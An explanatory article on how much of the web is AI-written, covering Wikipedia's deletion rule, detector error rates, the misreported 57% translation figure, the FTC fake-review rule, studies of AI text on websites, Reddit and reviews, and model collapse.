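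In August 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some machine-written pages without the usual week of discussion. The page must contain evidence that nobody reviewed the text properly, such as remarks addressed to the chatbot's user or citations of works that don't exist. A suspicious style is not enough on its own. The link tag isn't conclusive either, because a person can find a source through ChatGPT and then write the paragraph unaided.

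Fragments and style are treated differently because the strength of a sign depends on how much more common it is in chatbot text than in human text. A sign can be rare in both and still be strong evidence. Hardly anyone writes "as I am an AI language model" in the middle of a medical report, so one occurrence is nearly conclusive, even though most chatbot text contains no such phrase.

Many readers associate the em dash with ChatGPT. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) examined medical preprints, which researchers post before peer review. Preprints that declared using AI were more likely to have an em dash in their discussion section, but most had none. Of the 57 papers from 2025 that explicitly denied using AI, 24.6% had one.

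If those denials are honest, an em dash is at most about twice as likely in a paper that declares AI use (under 50%) as in one written without it (24.6%). If an editor initially estimates that one paper in ten is AI-assisted, finding an em dash should raise that estimate to no more than about 18% (0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.246) ≈ 0.18). An editor who rejected papers on that basis would be wrong more than four times out of five. Em dashes can reveal a change across thousands of papers, because individual habits average out, but *Em-ergence of the em-dash* explicitly warns against using them to test a single paper.

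### The rule on fake reviews

Fake reviews were among the first places where the phrase appeared. In March 2023, before Motherboard's story, Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Generated Google Business Review Spam* (2023) showed a review containing it on a garage door company's Google listing. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024, applies whether or not anyone finds such a phrase. It prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews, AI-generated or not, that are attributed to people who do not exist or that misrepresent whether the reviewer had any experience of the product. The commission can seek civil penalties for knowing violations.

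The rule prohibits anyone acting for a business from inventing an experience with a product, even if they write every word themselves. A customer who has worn a waist trimmer can still ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest opinion of it. Neither a leftover phrase nor an AI-text detector can therefore establish whether a review breaks the rule. Investigators would need purchase records, payments or messages between a seller and a broker. This part of the rule applies mainly to the businesses that arrange fake reviews, because a website that merely hosts other people's reviews is not liable under it.

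In September 2024 the commission also used its older powers against unfair and deceptive practices to accuse Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing tool, of offering a service that produced detailed reviews with particulars the user had never supplied. A final order that December barred Rytr from selling a review-writing service. In December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set the order aside as an undue burden on AI innovation, but that same month it sent letters to ten companies warning them of possible violations of the rule.

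## How much of the web is AI-written, and whether that has made it worse

The 2023 warnings, including Filippo Menczer's, claimed that the web held far more machine-written text than anyone could see and that this text would make online information less reliable. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot to tidy up a page about opening hours adds to the AI text online without making the information less reliable.

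### The 57% figure

VICE's Motherboard helped spread a misleading figure about the amount of AI text on the web. Its January 2024 article *A 'Shocking' Amount of the Web Is Already AI-Translated Trash, Scientists Determine* said that most of the internet is translated, because 57.1% of the sentences in a new study existed in at least three languages. Later articles presented the figure as a measure of AI writing in general. Digital Trends' *57% of the internet may already be AI sludge* did mention translation below its headline. Business Insider India, citing Forbes, reported that 57% of internet content was AI-generated and that an expert expected 90% by 2025.

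In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) took pairs of sentences that software had matched across languages and merged the pairs into groups. If an English sentence matched one in French and another in German, all three went into one group. Of the resulting 6.38 billion sentences, 57.1% belonged to groups covering three or more languages.

That calculation included only sentences with at least one translation, and most sentences on the web have none. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying web data had a match in any other language, so the equivalent figure for English as a whole must be below 10%. The 57.1% also includes originals, so if a person writes a sentence and a program translates it into two languages, all three versions are counted. The web data dates from December 2017 to February 2020, so none of it came from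 ChatGPT.

Thompson and colleagues found that translations of sentences that appeared in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than those of sentences that appeared in two, which suggests that machines produced them. Such translations make up a large part of the online text in languages that have little of it. When the researchers looked up a sample of the English sentences, most came from low-effort articles on subjects like "six tips for new boat owners". Somebody had apparently produced these articles in English and translated them in bulk to earn advertising money, years before chatbots could also write them.

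### A third of new websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured AI writing directly. They sampled pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025 by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps dated copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any host. They removed menus and other clutter from the earliest copy of each page, then kept the longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words and was in English.

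The researchers compared four AI-text detectors before choosing one. Binoculars wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of up to ten words and 17.9% of those between 11 and 50 words. It also caught fewer AI texts when they included a web page's code. DivEye gave the same text entirely different scores with and without that code. Desklib did well in English but less well in French, Japanese and Mandarin. Pangram v3, a commercial product, made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, though it missed the output of two models from before the chatbot era.

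That perfect score comes from small tests. The length comparison used 20 human texts in each length band, and a detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still classify all 20 correctly about 12% of the time. The archived pages are better evidence. Pangram flagged almost no text from before ChatGPT's release, and it would have flagged much more if it often mistook ordinary web pages for AI writing. Pangram gave the researchers a grant to use its software, but they applied for it after choosing the detector.

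By mid-2025, Dolezal and colleagues classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. That category covers a shopkeeper's page written with some help from AI as well as the fake news sites that NewsGuard tracks. Because each host supplied at most one page a month, a personal blog counted as much as a national newspaper. The AI share of what people read could therefore be quite different.

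### Why detector errors matter

The same detector can be reliable on one set of pages and unreliable on another, depending on what share of them are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written pages (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If 5% of 10,000 pages are AI-written, it flags 475 of the 500 AI pages and 95 of the 9,500 human pages, so about 17% of the flagged pages are false positives. If 35% are AI-written, it flags 3,325 AI pages and 65 human ones, and only about 2% of the flagged pages are false positives.

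The flagged share is close to the true share in both cases, at 5.7% and 33.9%. Anyone who knows the error rates can correct it by subtracting the false positive rate, then dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In the first case this gives (0.057 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.05, which is the true share.

The error rates are hard to know. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set an open version of Pangram to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. With a false positive rate of 4.5%, nearly half of the flagged pages in the 5% example would be human-written.

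An accurate average is also little help to an individual writer whose work is flagged. In October 2026, days after the award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-written. The writer denied using AI, and the matter was still open when Visokay and colleagues described it.

### Old pages and new ones

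The web also holds many pages from before ChatGPT. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 random English pages from a July 2026 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public web archive. They found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of all the pages and in 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The second figure matches the result from the Internet Archive, but it is weaker confirmation than it seems because Pew could find dates on only 10% to 15% of pages, which are not a random subset, and both teams used detectors from Pangram.

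Visokay and colleagues estimated a much higher share. They scored 5.1 million Common Crawl pages from 2019 to 2026, added Binoculars as a second detector for pages with English text, and corrected for both kinds of error. Their estimate for August 2026 is about 24% of all pages with enough text to analyse, and 32.8% of English-only ones.

Two studies of English pages used the same archive and the same open detector a month apart, but their estimates differ by a factor of three. Correcting for missed AI text explains only a little of this gap. If the detector catches about 72.5% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, Pew's 10% becomes roughly 13%. The larger study also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters and apparently used a looser threshold, since Pew's threshold flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Until someone scores the same pages both ways, the evidence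 supports only a broad range, between a tenth and a third of English pages.

The studies agree more on where AI text appears. Both found far less of it on government and university sites than on .com sites. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% in the least central, which has many small-business and personal sites. The two least central groups accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021. Many of those pages may have few readers, so AI text could make up a much smaller share of what a typical person sees than of the web as a whole.

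People still claim that AI writes most of the web. The Decoder's *Misleading claims that most web content is now AI-generated are spreading* criticised one study that called a text AI-generated if a detector flagged at least 51% of its words. The label doesn't show why somebody published the text or who is responsible for it, which matter more to a reader than the percentage.

### Six fears about quality

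Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had got worse. They asked US adults about six feared effects of AI text, then looked for each effect in the archived pages. They measured each effect month by month and checked whether it correlated with the share of AI text. They counted a correlation as significant if its p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two were unrelated, was below 0.05.

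| Feared effect | Adults who agreed | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer unique ideas and viewpoints | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More false information | 75.1% | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Sanitised, artificially cheerful writing | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
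| Fewer links to sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Longer text that says less | 60.7% | How far a compression program could shrink the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Loss of individual style | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences between pages | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the narrowing of ideas and the shift towards cheerfulness were statistically significant. Both would also meet the stricter threshold of about 0.008 that statisticians often use when running six tests at once. But the share of AI text rose through most of the three-year period, so anything else that rose over that time would also correlate with it.

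Comparing AI pages directly with the others avoids that problem. The AI pages were much more positive, scoring 0.70 for positive sentiment against 0.34 for the rest. Some of that difference may reflect what people use chatbots for, since sales pages are cheerful whoever writes them. The AI pages were also a third more similar to one another in meaning, but pages in both groups had very little in common. The AI pages scored 0.070 for similarity and the others 0.053, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

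The researchers found no significant evidence that factual accuracy or stylistic diversity had fallen, although most of the people surveyed believed that both had. The accuracy result is less certain than the others because it rests on a small sample. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online each checked the claims from five pages. That makes at most 250 pages over the whole period, or fewer than eight a month. If one claim in ten were false, a month's measured error rate would typically be off by about five percentage points by chance, which could easily hide a moderate rise in errors.

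The checkers could also answer that there was not enough evidence, and only claims that evidence contradicted counted as errors. If a chatbot invents a detail about the history of a small hotel, no source may contradict it, so it isn't counted. This is a serious gap, because plausible inventions are the kind of falsehood people associate with chatbots.

The style result is also hard to interpret, because three-character sequences depend on a page's subject and vocabulary as well as its voice. Two pages in the same bland tone can share few sequences if one is about plumbing and the other about tax. The correlation was in the direction people feared, but it was not significant. With about 33 monthly values, it would have had to reach roughly 0.34.

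The survey had 853 participants, and about 300 answered the question about each effect. Among those who took a side, people who seldom used AI agreed with the fears more often than regular users did (88.3% against 76.2%). The gap was wider between people with an unfavourable view of AI's effect on society and everyone else (91.3% against 71.1%). Every statement described a harm, which probably raised agreement somewhat, because some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey.

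The belief about false information doesn't necessarily contradict the test. Survey respondents were asked whether they were encountering more errors themselves, and they may be seeing them in chatbots' answers or on social media, where the researchers did not look. The researchers' sample can't show much about reviews or posts. A site like Amazon could contribute only one page a month however many reviews it carried, the longest paragraph on a product page is often the seller's description, and most reviews and tweets are shorter than 100 words.

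### Reviews and social media posts

The best independent estimate for social media covers Reddit. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on comments from 51 large communities between 2022 and 2024. They found that machine-written text was marginal overall but reached up to 9% in some communities in some months. r/askscience reached 6.3% in July 2023, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. The machine-written comments received about as many votes as human ones, so readers either did not notice or did not mind.

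These figures are deliberately conservative. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector was at least 99% confident. They also excluded comments shorter than about 200 words, which left 9 million of the original 38 million and removed any spammer who posts only one-line replies.

*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a different detector and also found little AI-written text on Reddit, where the share flagged rose from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024. On Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora, it rose from about 2% to between 37% and 39%. The detector's false positive rate was below 2% on all three sites, so false positives could account for much of the Reddit figure but very little of the other two.

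More recent numbers come from Pangram, which sells AI detection. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's users saw many longer posts that it classed as fully AI-generated: 41% of those on LinkedIn, about a third on X and a tenth on Reddit. PPC Land reported that the data covers about a million posts of at least 50 words, from people who had installed Pangram's browser extension and agreed to share their results. People who install an AI detector may well read different things from everyone else.

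Pangram's detector also flagged 909 of nearly 30,000 reviews of best-selling Amazon products as AI-written, or about 3%, according to Retail TouchPoints. Because that share is so low, even a small false positive rate would distort it. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human reviews, nearly a third of the 909 would be mistakes.

Independent researchers have found signs that AI affects online reviews, but they haven't measured what share of reviews it writes. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examines more than 13 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses. It compares verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed purchase or experience, with unverified ones in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model releases. Fake reviews are much easier to post unverified, so cheaper or better AI should affect unverified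 reviews more.

In the week after such an event, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models, not price cuts, drove the effect. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack their competitors, but acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters may be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints. The changes were small, and the method cannot measure what proportion of all reviews AI wrote.

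### Models that learn from AI text

One worry is that AI text on the web will damage later AI systems, which learn from the web. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made this idea famous under the name model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety when trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

When models are trained on other models' writing, rare things disappear first. If a model learns from 1,000 human sentences, one of which contains an unusual word, and then writes 1,000 sentences with a 1-in-1,000 chance of using the word in each, there is a 37% chance that the word appears in none of them (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). A second model trained only on those sentences would then have no examples of the word, and neither would any later model trained only on the previous one's output.

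Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the damage depends on discarding the human text. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models did not keep getting worse. In the example, the sentence with the unusual word would stay in the collection, so every later model could learn from it. The web is closer to this setup than to the original experiment, because people can still train models on archived pages from before 2022.

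The reply holds only if there is enough human text to keep. English has plenty, but Thompson and colleagues studied languages in which much of the web was poor machine translation even before ChatGPT, and these are far less protected. Dolezal and colleagues think a 35% AI share among new sites makes model collapse a practical concern rather than a theoretical risk, mainly for the first stage of training, which uses the most web text. They leave open whether training on a mixture of text from many companies' models does as much harm as training a model on its own output.

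AI search tools could be affected sooner because they read web pages while answering a question, without needing to be retrained. In June 2026, Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reported on simulations by Graphite, a firm that advises companies on how to appear in AI search results. Graphite gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic real web pages as sources and asked them questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best. It then turned their answers into articles and supplied those as sources for the next round. Over successive rounds, the models became more likely to make the same recommendations.

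Graphite has a commercial reason to draw attention to the subject, and the simulations do not show that real search tools are narrowing in this way. A real tool can still find a restaurant critic's review, and its developers can change which pages it ranks highly. Agreement is also not always bad, since everyone who asks when a shop closes should get the same answer. However, Axios reported that companies are already trying to influence the results by publishing rankings that favour their own products, hoping chatbots will cite them.
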